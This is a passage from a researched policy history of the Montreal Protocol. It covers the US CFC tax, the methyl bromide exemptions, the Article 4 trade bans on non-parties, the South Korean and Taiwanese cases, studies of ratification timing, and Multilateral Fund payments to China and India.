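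### The American tax on CFCs

American users also faced a tax from 1990. Congress passed it in 1989 for eight chemicals and later added twelve more, according to *CFC Phaseout*, a summary by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American advocacy group. The rate depended on how much ozone each chemical destroys. For the main CFCs it began at $1.37 a pound, about twice the chemicals' own price, and rose during the 1990s until they cost about six times as much as before. Recycled CFCs were exempt, which made recovering them worthwhile.

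American producers stood to gain billions of dollars from the scarcity that the cap on CFCs created. The tax on CFCs moved part of that gain to the Treasury, which collected $360 million in 1990 and over $1 billion in 1994. Such a tax pushes sales below the cap only if it is larger than the price rise that scarcity would cause anyway; otherwise it just changes who gets the money. ILSR credits the tax and the caps jointly with the rapid phase-out and does not separate their effects. The tax came too late to have started the research into substitutes, since patenting had already taken off. It probably did more to speed up users' switch to substitutes, by removing the price advantage of CFCs.

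The tax also protected domestic firms from foreign rivals. Importers of CFCs paid it, and exporters got it back. Importers of goods made with CFCs paid according to the average amount American factories used to make the same kind of product, or 5% where the tax authorities had no figure. Economists propose the same kind of border adjustment for climate policy, where the right charge is hard to calculate. It was manageable for CFCs because the law covered only twenty chemicals and officials were willing to use averages and a default rate.

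### Methyl bromide

In the 1990s governments applied the same treaty to methyl bromide, a toxic gas that kills fungi, weeds, insects and worms. Growers inject it about two feet into the ground before planting and cover the soil with plastic sheets, but 50–95% of it still escapes into the air, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. Its bromine destroys ozone more efficiently than chlorine. Scientists advising the parties calculated in 1995 that ending production by 2001 would do more for the ozone layer than any other step the parties could still take.

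The United States was the largest producer and user of methyl bromide. It used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, almost 40% of the world total, and about half of its use was on tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California. The American government at first wanted a fast phase-out, for a reason that resembles DuPont's in 1986. The Clean Air Act already obliged it to end domestic use, and a worldwide deadline of 2000 would have bound foreign growers as well. France and Israel, which had large producers of their own, resisted. In 1997 the parties eventually agreed that industrial countries would stop by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. The United States then moved its own deadline from 2001 to 2005. Gareau thinks the likely reason is that keeping the earlier date would have given European strawberry growers four more years with the chemical than American growers.

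The 1997 agreement also allowed exemptions. For CFCs, a country seeking an exemption had to show that a use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, it had to show that no technically and economically feasible alternative was available and that going without would cause "a significant market disruption". The treaty's experts could judge the alternatives, but the requesting government decided what counted as market disruption, which could now include lost sales by some of its own growers.

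American growers made full use of this test. Economists at the University of California, Davis, funded by the California Strawberry Commission, estimated that losing methyl bromide would hurt some growers and let competing regions take their market share. The growers were thinking particularly of China, which had replaced the United States in 2003 as the largest supplier of strawberries to Japan. But Chinese growers used very little methyl bromide, so their advantage must have come from something else. Gareau points to the cost of labour and land, and cites a 2005 study by the economist Norman, which found that growers would bear only a fraction of the costs stated in the American request.

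The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned against the exemptions, says in *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer* that the American request for 2005 exemptions astonished other governments and originally covered more than 60% of American use. When the parties did not approve the request at their 2003 meeting in Nairobi, the American delegate warned that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported such treaties. Gareau reads this as a threat to withdraw. In 2004 the parties approved most of what the United States had asked for.

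The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) lists the amounts approved for industrial countries in its *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

| Year | United States (tonnes) | European Community (tonnes) | All industrial countries (tonnes) | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 4,393 | 16,050 | 60% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 689 | 9,161 | 74% |
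| 2009 | 4,262 | 0 | 5,255 | 81% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 0 | 2,343 | 88% |
| 2013 | 562 | 0 | 611 | 92% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0 | 270 | 87% |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0% |

European growers also received exemptions for methyl bromide at first. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2004) lists the amounts the parties approved that year for 2006, including 697 tonnes for Italian tomato growers and 499 for Spanish strawberry growers. The American amounts included 2,223 tonnes for tomatoes, 1,523 for strawberries and 132 for turf grass. The main difference came later, when European countries gave up their exemptions within four years and the United States took twelve.

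Americans had more methyl bromide available than the exemptions covered. According to EPA, US companies held 12,994 tonnes in stock at the end of 2004, more than the 7,170 tonnes growers used under the exemptions in 2005. The rules allowed new production only where existing stocks fell short, but the United States kept producing methyl bromide while it ran the stockpile down, to 158 tonnes by the end of 2014.

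The last American exemption for methyl bromide, for 2016, allowed 231.54 tonnes for strawberries and 3.24 for curing pork (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXVI/6*). NRDC attributes the decline to the Obama administration, which accepted that alternatives worked in other countries and that leading American growers were already using them. Canada kept its exemptions longest among industrial countries, at a few tonnes a year for young strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island, where concern about groundwater ruled out the other fumigants. It received 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and promised not to ask again (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVI/8*). In June 2025 Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of the gas on soil before planting (Farms.com, *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?*, 2025). The treaty still sets no limit on methyl bromide for fumigating internationally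 traded goods against pests, although the UNEP Ozone Secretariat reports that experts told the parties in November 2025 that substitutes exist for most treatments before shipment.

### Why the same treaty worked more slowly

The same treaty covered CFCs and methyl bromide, with the same regular reviews, expert panels and later deadlines for developing countries. Both industries were also concentrated. Gareau names only five main producers of methyl bromide, and one of them, Atochem, also made CFCs. Neither the treaty's design nor the number of producers can explain most of the difference.

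Gareau's explanation is that the CFC makers had substitutes to sell. Jonathan Banks, who co-chaired the treaty's methyl bromide committee, observed that the methyl bromide industry made no alternatives and so had no business interest in them. Its producers sat on the committee from the beginning, and the committee's leaders reported the kind of obstruction they had feared from the CFC makers but never met. DuPont could replace lost CFC sales with a more expensive product, but a fumigant maker lost a customer whenever a grower turned to steam, resistant plants or a competitor's chemical.

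A lack of alternatives explains less. In 1998 the committee reported that growers and other users had alternatives for 95% of their uses of methyl bromide, and that no crop depended on it. By that standard, farmers in 1998 were better placed than refrigerator makers had been in 1987. But a refrigerant that works in a compressor in Ohio also works in one in Osaka, whereas whether a soil treatment is usable depends on the local pests, climate and pesticide rules, so growers can always argue that tests done elsewhere don't apply to them. Growers of fresh and frozen fruit also compete on price with foreign growers, some of whom had until 2015 to phase out methyl bromide, so they could not pass on extra costs as easily as refrigerator makers could.

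The looser exemption test slowed the phase-out, but it was partly a result of the same pressures, since governments wrote it after American farmers had spent years opposing controls. The CFC and fumigant cases also differed in more than whether manufacturers had a substitute to sell. By 2003, public alarm over the ozone hole had faded and a different administration was in office in Washington.

Even so, American growers stopped. Their exemptions from 2005 to 2016 totaled about 41,900 tonnes, less than two years of American use at the 1991 rate. They had to renew each request in front of other governments, and the parties often approved less than requested. In one case, the United States asked for 692 tonnes for 2013 and got 562. The long delay did avoidable damage, but the exemptions probably helped keep the United States in the treaty while its farmers changed their methods.

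## Bans on trade with countries outside the ozone treaty

The Montreal limits bound only members, so a company such as Formosa Plastic could have built its CFC plant in a non-member country and sold to customers in member countries. Governments wrote Article 4 to prevent such sales. It bars members from trading the controlled chemicals, and some goods that contain them, with non-members. Barrett considers it the main incentive countries had to join, and the policy researcher Duncan Brack concluded in a 1996 report that the trade provisions had contributed significantly to attracting members. There is less statistical evidence for this view than its popularity suggests, partly because governments had several other reasons to join.

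### The 1987 text and the present one

UNEP's *Article 4* has eight paragraphs in its 1987 wording and ten in the amended wording now in force. Most of the new text repeats the original bans for chemicals that governments added to the treaty later.

| Paragraph | 1987 text | Present text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imports of the chemicals | Ban within a year of the treaty's entry into force | Ban from 1 January 1990 for the original CFCs and halons, with later dates for each added group |
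| 2. Exports of the chemicals | Ban from 1993, for developing-country parties only | Ban for all parties, from 1993 for the original chemicals |
| 3. Goods containing them | List within three years, import ban a year later | The same for CFCs, halons and a few others, but not for HCFCs, methyl bromide or HFCs |
| 4. Goods made with them | Decide within five years whether a ban is feasible | The same, with a deadline of 1 January 1994 for the original chemicals |
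| 5. Technology | Discourage exports | Discourage exports "to the fullest practicable extent" |
| 6. Subsidies, aid and credits | No new ones for exports that help outsiders make the chemicals | The same, for more chemicals |
| 7. Recycling equipment and substitutes | Exempt from paragraphs 5 and 6 | The same |
| 8. Outsiders that meet the limits | Members may import from them | Members may import from them and export to them |
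| 9. Who counts as an outsider | No definition | Any state that has not accepted the limits on the chemical in question |
| 10. Review | None | Consider by 1996 whether to add HCFCs and methyl bromide |

The largest change is in paragraph 2, which covers exports to countries outside the treaty. Under the 1987 text, industrial countries could still sell CFCs to these countries, though from 1993 such sales counted toward the seller's own consumption limit. That rule would not have stopped a developing country from becoming the outsiders' supplier, because developing countries could raise their consumption to 0.3 kg a person before the treaty limited them. The drafters therefore banned developing countries' exports to outsiders outright, and the London Amendment of 1990 extended the ban to every party. After that, a country that had refrigerators but no CFC factory would lose the coolant needed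 to service them if it stayed outside the treaty.

The import ban in paragraph 1 closes members' markets to CFCs from countries outside the treaty. It covers only the chemicals themselves, so the parties had to define how a chemical differs from a product containing it. Under the rule they adopted, set out in the treaty's 1993 handbook, a CFC counts as a chemical if someone must transfer it to another container or machine before using it, as with a rail tank car or a small cylinder. An aerosol can is a product, because spraying it is the use. Until the parties acted on paragraph 3, countries outside the treaty could therefore still export their CFCs to members in spray cans and refrigerators.

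To stop non-parties from selling ozone-depleting substances inside finished products, the parties adopted a list of products, Annex D, in Nairobi in June 1991. It entered into force on 27 May 1992, and members then had a year to ban the listed goods from non-parties. UNEP's *Annex D* covers refrigerators, freezers, air conditioners, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers and insulation boards. It also covers car and truck air conditioners "whether incorporated in vehicles or not", so a carmaker outside the treaty could not sell a car with CFC air conditioning to a member. The ban does not apply to a refrigerator that people bring with them when they move house.

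The treaty allows no reservations, so a country cannot join and decline the trade rules. Countries could object to the product list, though, and Singapore, a large trading port, did. By the end of 1992 Singapore intended to drop its objection for most of the list, but not for aerosols or for commercial refrigeration and air conditioning. Governments never extended the product ban to chemicals added to the treaty later, so a member may still import an air conditioner filled with HFCs from a country that has not accepted any limit on HFCs.

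Paragraphs 5 and 6 concern new factories. Paragraph 5's duty to discourage technology exports is weak, since a sale can go ahead even if a government discourages it. Paragraph 6's rule on credits is stronger because governments control their own export finance, which builders of chemical plants may well want. Neither rule could do much to stop production in a country that already knew how to make CFCs. Paragraph 7 exempts exports that would help countries outside the treaty stop using the chemicals.

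### Why the parties did not ban goods made with CFCs

Paragraph 4 left open whether members should ban imports of goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. In 1993 the parties decided, in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage, and asked their expert panel to keep the matter under review. They gave no reasons, but a ban would have been hard to enforce. A customs officer can find the coolant in a refrigerator but cannot tell from a circuit board which solvent the factory used. Members would have had to inspect factories in countries that had no obligations under the treaty, and some factories presumably cleaned one product with CFC-113 and another with water.

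The American tax on CFCs covered imports made with them by relying on averages. An average is tolerable for a tax, because an importer whose goods contain less than average overpays a little. A ban has to admit or refuse each product, so one based on averages would have shut out goods made without any CFCs.

A ban based on how goods are made would also have been harder to defend legally. In 1991 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade rules that the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995, ruled against an American ban on tuna imports that was based on how foreign fleets caught the fish.

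By 1993 there was less reason to take these risks, because electronics firms were already giving up CFC-113. Barrett thinks the treaty turned out not to need the abandoned ban. The possibility of a ban may still have had some effect. Between 1987 and 1993, when most of the industry was choosing new cleaning methods, an electronics exporter outside the treaty could not rule out losing its main markets.

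### Outsiders that met the limits anyway

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lifts the trade bans for a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds, from data the country has submitted, that it fully complies with the limits and with Article 4 itself. An exempt country must therefore apply the same bans to other non-parties, so they can't trade through it to avoid them.

Colombia was the first country the parties exempted. It had not become a party by the end of 1992 but had shown that it met the limits, and its exemption began on 1 January 1993, the same day as the export ban. The parties also offered a provisional exemption to any other non-party that sent in its data by 31 March 1993. Later that year, in UNEP's *Decision V/3*, they extended the exemption for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which were still ratifying the London Amendment, on condition that each proved its compliance again the next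 year.

Later cases arose because paragraph 9 treats a country as a non-party for each group of chemicals whose limits it has not accepted, so a committed member that was slow to ratify an amendment could face the bans. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists exemptions related to the 1999 Beijing Amendment for Belgium, Poland and Portugal, for Tajikistan, and for a group of seven that included Kenya, Ecuador and Bahrain. In all, the parties exempted at least fifteen countries by name. Most were waiting for a parliament or ministry to finish its paperwork, and penalizing them would not have protected the ozone layer.

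The exemption made the bans fairer by sparing countries that met the treaty's limits without signing it. However, paragraph 8 requires compliance with Article 2, which contains the industrial countries' limits, and does not mention the later deadlines for developing countries in Article 5. On that wording, a developing country outside the treaty had to meet the stricter timetable to keep trading, although it would have had ten more years as a member. This gave poorer countries a further reason to join, but it also made the exemption less even-handed.

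Paragraph 8 also mattered for trade law. GATT requires a member to treat all other members' goods alike and forbids most import and export bans. Article XX allows exceptions, including measures to protect health and, if a country also restricts its own production or consumption, measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources. Measures under either exception must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail".

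A ban on trade with every non-signatory could have been challenged under that last test, because it would have treated a country that had phased out CFCs without joining the same as one that was expanding production. With paragraph 8, a government could argue that the relevant condition was a country's CFC policy and that it treated countries with the same policy alike. In a notification to the WTO (*Corea, República de #9071 (v.1)*), South Korea cites both the conservation exception and the Montreal Protocol as grounds for a trade restriction.

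No government has brought a case against the ozone bans under GATT or the WTO, so no panel has ruled on this argument. A case became less likely with each new member, because a country that accepted the bans by joining is in a poor position to complain about them.

### How the penalty grew with membership

When few countries belong to a treaty, an exporter they shut out can sell elsewhere. Suppose a refrigerator maker sells 100 units abroad, spread evenly over the world's markets, and each market that stays open can absorb a quarter more than before. If half the world joins the treaty, the maker loses 50 sales and recovers 12.5 of them in the other half, a net loss of 37.5. If nine-tenths of the world joins, it loses 90 and recovers only 2.5, a net loss of 87.5. The loss more than doubles even though membership does not quite double, because each new member also removes a place to redirect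 the goods. The same effect pushed the ten-country example past its tipping point.

Reaching that point is difficult, but the treaty's rule on entry into force helped. The Protocol could take effect only once at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. No early member had to cut alone, and from the first day outsiders faced a bloc that accounted for most of the market. The threshold worked much like the minimum membership in Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiment. Countries also gained no easier terms by waiting, because late joiners immediately had to meet all the obligations that applied to the founders, apart from the allowances for developing countries.

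Outsiders could also believe that members would carry out the bans, because members had little to lose by doing so. Keeping out foreign CFCs and refrigerators protected the sales of members' own manufacturers. Barrett argues that the threat was credible because a ban would prevent leakage. The EC's exporters had the most to lose from a ban, but they could regain customers who joined the treaty, so they had a reason to want those customers in it.

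Barrett adds that the parties never had to impose the restrictions. But the bans were legally in force from 1990, and in 1993 the parties told their secretariat to remind non-parties that the restrictions applied to all of them. He is right in the sense that few countries felt the full effect, because most had joined or obtained an exemption before the harsher rules began.

The parties also avoided applying the bans where many countries remained outside, most clearly with HCFCs. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 introduced limits on these chemicals, but the list of ratifications in the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix C to Subpart A of Part 82* (2012) shows that China, India and Russia had still not accepted it in January 2003. The ban on trading HCFCs with outsiders was to begin a year later. Instead of cutting off most of the developing world, the parties agreed in 2003 not to count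 developing countries as outsiders for HCFCs until their own limits took effect, so members' willingness to refuse trade with China was never tested.

Governments added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992, but the United States did not include the ban on trading it with non-parties in its regulations until July 2003, with EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2003).

### South Korea and Taiwan

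South Korea and Taiwan depended on exporting manufactured goods, many of which contained CFCs or were cleaned with them in the factory. Their main markets in North America, Europe and Japan joined the treaty early, so if trade bans change countries' behavior, they should have changed South Korea's and Taiwan's.

South Korea had not joined when the Protocol took effect in 1989. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, it acceded on 27 February 1992 and accepted the London Amendment on 10 December 1992. Accession takes effect after 90 days, so South Korea became a party on 27 May 1992, the same day the list of banned products took effect. The general ban on exporting CFCs to non-members began in January 1993, and members had until May 1993 to stop importing the listed products from non-members. The London Amendment extended the treaty to more chemicals. It bound South Korea from March 1993,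 five months before members had to stop exporting those chemicals to countries that had not accepted the amendment.

South Korea accepted the treaty and its first amendment within ten months, just as the bans on what it bought and sold were about to start. This timing is what one would expect if the government joined to avoid exclusion, but it isn't proof. The dates may have coincided by chance, and the ozone science had become much firmer since 1987.

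South Korea, a party to the treaty, later broke the same rules. In UNEP's *Decision XXII/16* (2010), the parties found that it had exported 37 tonnes of HCFCs in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a country that had not accepted the Copenhagen Amendment. They took no further action because South Korea had already stopped authorising such exports. The quantities were small, but the case shows that the secretariat's trade data could expose a breach and that a member would stop when the others raised it.

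Taiwan is the more revealing case because it could not join. The United Nations does not recognise it as a state, so it had no vote in the treaty's meetings and no claim on the Multilateral Fund. It copied the treaty's rules anyway. The government set up a working group across ministries in 1989 and began regulating the chemicals in 1993, according to *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2024), a case study of Taiwan. Halon consumption reached zero in 1994 and CFC consumption in 1996.

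Those are the industrial countries' deadlines, which came more than a decade before those for developing members. Taiwan's HCFC limits also follow the industrial timetable, with cuts to 65% of the baseline in 2004, 25% in 2010, 10% in 2015 and 0.5% in 2020. Taiwan may have chosen this timetable because, under paragraph 8, a non-party could claim full compliance only by meeting the limits in Article 2. None of the listed exemptions is for Taiwan, so it probably relied on its trading partners to accept its conduct in practice. By the early 2000s Taiwan no longer produced CFCs, the business Formosa Plastic had planned in 1989. The only ozone-depleting chemicals it still produced were HCFCs, from a single manufacturer that stopped in 2005.

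Taiwan's record comes close to isolating the effect of trade pressure, because neither payments nor a say in the treaty's decisions can account for it. Trade pressure may not have been the only cause, since Taiwan also had a diplomatic interest in looking like a responsible state, and its electronics firms could adopt cleaning methods that foreign competitors had already developed. The OECD paper *Policy and entrepreneurial responses to the Montreal Protocol* examined how governments and electronics firms responded in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and found that those with quotas had been highly effective in cutting CFC use. The trade threat can explain why an exporting economy adopted quotas, but domestic policy then determined how fast consumption fell.

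### Whether the bans caused countries to join

Economists have mostly used game theory to study why states join environmental treaties, according to *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of the smaller empirical literature. The effect of the trade bans is hard to isolate in the data because every country faced the same bans on the same dates, which leaves no comparison group. Governments also adopted the general export ban and the Multilateral Fund at the same 1990 meeting in London, so a wave of ratifications after it could be due to either or both.

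The economists Kurt Beron, James Murdoch and Wim Vijverberg made an early attempt in *Why Cooperate?* (2003) to test whether economic power over a country affected its decision to ratify. Their statistical model treated ratification as a yes-or-no decision and allowed one government's choice to depend on the choices of others. They found little evidence for some of the influences they had expected, including this kind of pressure. If trade threats had driven ratification, one might expect their effect to appear in these results.

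*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) uses the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate a game in which every government decides in each period whether to join. The net benefit of membership rises over time and can also depend on what other countries do. Economists call the decisions strategic complements if each new member makes joining more attractive to the others, and strategic substitutes if each new member makes it more tempting to free ride.

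Ratification dates move closer together if each ratification hastens the others, and further apart if it delays them. Suppose that joining would become worthwhile for three countries in 1989, 1992 and 1995 if each ignored the others. If each ratification brings the remaining dates forward by two years, they join in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If it pushes them back by two years, they join in 1989, 1994 and 1999. A researcher sees only the actual dates, so has to use a model to estimate when each country would have joined on its own, and the conclusion depends on how accurate those estimates are.

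Wagner's estimates suggest that ratifications of the Montreal Protocol sped up further ratifications. Trade bans would have this effect, whereas free riding would slow later ratifications, so the result counts against the idea that ozone was an ordinary free-rider problem. It is weaker evidence that trade bans were the cause, because countries may also follow one another to protect their reputations, or because substitutes become cheaper as more countries adopt them. Wagner explored possible mechanisms by rerunning the estimated model under different rules, but these counterfactual experiments are only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

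Differences in design help explain why the two studies disagree. A yes-or-no outcome does not distinguish a country that ratified in 1988 from one that ratified two years later, and once nearly every country has joined, most of the remaining information is in the timing. Wagner uses that information, but doing so requires stronger assumptions, for example that membership becomes steadily more attractive. The studies also test for different kinds of influence. Pressure that depends on economic power over particular countries can be weak even if growing membership as a whole matters a great deal. The weak 2003 result is therefore not strong evidence that the bans failed, and Wagner's result is better evidence of momentum than that the bans worked.

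Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, examined whether momentum is common by estimating a similar model from the ratification dates of global environmental treaties between 1980 and 2020. In their version, countries can differ, can leave a treaty as well as join it, and may be unsure how much they will gain when others ratify. Their simulations indicate that rules that strengthen complementarity, as a trade ban does, would bring every country into a treaty sooner. But most environmental treaties have no trade ban like Montreal's. If countries follow one another into those treaties as well, the bunching of Montreal ratifications is weaker evidence of Article 4's effect.

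### What else could explain near-universal membership

Full membership is not rare among UN treaties. Barrett noted in 2008 that only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia remained outside the UN's 1992 climate convention, which has no trade ban and does not require any country to cut emissions. It is harder to explain why so many countries joined the Montreal Protocol, which did require cuts.

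The Protocol also required little of many developing countries at first. Their consumption was far below 0.3 kg a person, and the limits did not apply to them for ten years. A small country with no CFC industry gave up almost nothing by ratifying and kept its supply of coolant. From 1990 it could also apply to the Multilateral Fund. Substitutes were improving every year. Ozone loss also harms every country, whereas moderate warming benefits some. DeSombre (2000) counts 170 parties in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* but calls the case "remarkably particular", because the conditions that helped it may not recur.

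The trade bans could have mattered even if these explanations are right, and some of the explanations depend on the bans. Cheap substitutes made it easier for countries to give in to the threat of a ban, and the grace period would have encouraged members to build export factories if they could have sold to outsiders. The bans probably mattered most to countries that bought CFCs or sold goods containing them abroad. They put less pressure on a country that could make its own CFCs and sell its refrigerators at home. China and India were outside the treaty when it entered into force, and each had its own CFC producers and a home market with hundreds of millions of households that did not yet own a refrigerator.

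## Paying China and India to join

In January 1988 the US State Department asked its embassies in Beijing and New Delhi how to persuade the two governments to ratify the Montreal Protocol. The cable, *Montreal Protocol on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (U.S. Department of State, 1988), noted that China and India used few of the controlled chemicals but might use far more in future. It suggested that the diplomats mention, among other points, the coming bans on imports from countries outside the treaty. Both governments could therefore see early on what staying out might cost them. Even so, China did not join until 1991 and India until 1992, after the parties had agreed to pay developing countries to give up CFCs.

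### A ten-year delay and no money

Besides the ten-year delay, the 1987 treaty promised developing countries cooperation on technical assistance. Its text did not mention financial help, according to Talbot's 1992 legal commentary, *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*.

A delay was worth little to a country that was building a CFC industry. By 1989 China had twelve CFC plants and India had four, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010). Most of the Chinese plants were new, so closing them early would waste much of the investment. Demand was also about to rise sharply. Fewer than one in ten Chinese families owned a refrigerator, and the environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote that China planned to supply 200 million households. India's CFC use was growing by 30% a year. Switching to substitutes was also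 expected to be expensive. CFC coolant cost about $0.50 a pound in 1987, and forecasters expected HFC-134a to cost $3 in 1994.

Both governments also thought the burden was unfair. In 1987, industrial countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs.

China and India could have undone much of what the treaty achieved. At the treaty's allowance of 0.3 kg a person, China's 1.1 billion people and India's roughly 850 million would have used about 585,000 tonnes a year, nearly three-quarters of the world output of the two main CFCs that producers reported for 1987. Even as members, they could have used that much until the grace period ended. Talbot cites an estimate that CFC production would more than double if China, India, Brazil and Indonesia all joined and used their full allowance. The industrial countries therefore needed China and India both to sign and to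 switch to other chemicals before hundreds of millions of families bought their first refrigerator.

### The bargaining over a fund

Zhao and Ortolano interviewed officials for *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* and found that China's ministries had disagreed about the treaty. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would close its new plants, and the State Planning Commission thought the treaty would slow economic growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the refrigerator makers, wanted to ratify because its factories would otherwise lose their export markets. Despite this, the ministries agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed money and technology.

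At a conference in London in March 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed a fund that industrial countries would pay for entirely, and asked them to supply the costlier substitutes for free. Later that year, Chinese delegates formally proposed a fund at the parties' first meeting, in Helsinki. India lobbied alongside them.

The European Community supported a fund, though its members argued over how to divide the bill. The United States opposed one, and in Geneva in May 1990 its negotiators offered help only through existing organisations such as the World Bank, using money already in their budgets. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, had led the opposition. According to Time, Senator Al Gore called the policy "pigheaded and obstinate" and predicted that Sununu would reverse it. He did so on 15 June, two weeks before the parties met in London, under pressure from Congress,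 the United Nations and other governments.

In the statement announcing the change, Sununu (1990) gave three conditions for any such fund. Scientists had to understand the causes and effects of the problem, there had to be strong evidence that the agreed steps would solve it, and the cost had to be "reasonable and predictable". Ozone met all three, but the conditions also gave the administration grounds for refusing a similar fund for climate change, where the cost was far larger and harder to predict.

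At the London meeting in June 1990, the parties set up an interim Multilateral Fund of $160 million for 1991–1993, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) does not name those countries, but Talbot reports that the extra money depended on China and India. Britain similarly offered at least $9 million, and up to $15 million if other major consumers joined. A 2013 opinion article in The Hindu says India had asked for $1 billion.

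The parties divided the cost using the scale that sets United Nations dues, with no country paying more than 25%. Some delegations had wanted each country to pay in proportion to the chemicals it used in 1986. Under the UN scale, the American share was $40 million, or $60 million if the Fund grew to its full size. Even the larger sum came to $20 million a year, a small fraction of the revenue from the American tax on CFCs.

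Technology transfer was harder to settle than money. India wanted the treaty to compel companies such as DuPont to share their substitutes, because it feared its industry would depend on chemicals it could not make. Western governments refused to override patents, and American negotiators regarded the demand as blackmail. According to The Hindu's article, the demand failed after China softened its position, which left India looking like the holdout. The parties agreed to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes "under fair and most favourable conditions", but this did not oblige companies to do anything. Western companies meanwhile proposed joint ventures in India. Under DuPont's terms, it would keep control of the technology and the safety standards and be paid for its part.

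India got more from another change to the treaty. The amended Article 5 recognises that developing countries' ability to meet the limits will depend on receiving money and technology. A developing country that cannot comply because it has not received them may notify the treaty's secretariat, and the parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case. Donors who failed to pay would therefore be in a weaker position to demand that developing countries comply.

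The Americans also obtained a clause intended to keep the Fund from setting a precedent. It states that the arrangement is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. But a year later Malaysia's delegate called the Fund precedent-setting and a possible model for the future.

### When the two countries joined

Indian and Chinese delegates left London saying they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. Secondary accounts disagree about what happened next. According to Pfluger, both countries signed in June 1990, one day apart. But in Hansard (1991), the record of British parliamentary debates, a minister reported on 27 June 1991 that China "would accede".

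China acceded to the Montreal Protocol on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, according to the United Nations' official list of ratifications, *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*. UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2008) shows that each accepted the London Amendment on the day it joined the Protocol. India's accession took effect in September 1992, less than four months before the general ban on exporting CFCs to non-members.

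After China's accession the parties raised the Fund from $160 million to $200 million, as agreed, which implies that China and India each accounted for $40 million of the conditional sum.

### How the Fund decides what to pay

The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra cost of using the permitted technology instead of the banned one. If a factory needs new machines anyway, the Fund pays only the additional cost of buying ones that use the permitted technology.

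Suppose a refrigerator maker must spend $1 million to alter its production line. The new coolant costs $200,000 a year more than CFC-12, but the new line wastes less material, which saves $50,000 a year. If the Fund covers the extra running costs for a two-year transition, the incremental cost is $1 million plus two years at $150,000, or $1.3 million. After that, the company or its customers bear the higher running cost. The parties' list of eligible costs also includes patents and royalties, retraining, and the early retirement of plants. Under the guidelines, officials should choose the most cost-effective option, check for double-counting, and consider how a country can avoid losing industry and export earnings.

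An Executive Committee of fourteen governments controls the Fund's money, with seven seats for developing countries and seven for the others. It tries to decide by consensus. If it has to vote, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. Neither side can therefore impose a decision on the other, which answered developing countries' fear of donor control. The United States had wanted the World Bank to run the Fund. Instead, the Bank manages investment projects and answers to the Committee, while UN agencies handle preparatory studies and the exchange of information.

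A country first draws up a national programme that describes its use of the chemicals and how it will end that use. It then submits projects, and the Committee must approve any that cost more than $500,000. Under the 1990 rules, agencies could decide on smaller projects, and a country could appeal their decisions to the Committee. The Fund may commit only money it has already received.

When the Fund approved projects one factory at a time, another factory could increase its output while the first one converted. China found this out when it missed its own targets for 1996. From 1998, starting with halons, it used a sector approach instead. The Fund agreed a total sum for a whole industry and paid it in yearly instalments, as long as the country met each year's reduction target. Chinese officials also liked this approach because it protected them against donors losing interest once developing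 countries had signed.

Plant closures followed the same pattern. In 1999 the Committee agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to shut down its CFC production, and India $82 million. Both payments came to between three and four dollars per kilogram of annual output, or roughly three years' sales at the 1987 American price. The plants could also keep selling under a shrinking quota while the money came in, so the owners probably did not do badly. China ended production in July 2007, two and a half years before the deadline, except for CFCs used in medical inhalers.

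### Payments against the trade threat

Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund the "dominant incentive" for China. Pfluger concludes that payments were the main factor for both countries and the threat of sanctions a supporting one. The timing fits this reading, since China and India knew about the trade bans from at least 1988 but refused to join until the parties created the Fund.

But the harsher trade bans began only in 1993, so a government could bargain for money until 1992 and lose little. The UN's list of accessions suggests that many countries timed their accession to the bans. Excluding new states that inherited their membership, about 15 countries joined in the eighteen months after the London meeting created the Fund. More than 40 joined in the next eighteen months, when the export and product bans began. Five acceded on 31 March 1993, the deadline for claiming a provisional exemption.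 Other events in 1992, such as the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, may have contributed to the increase.

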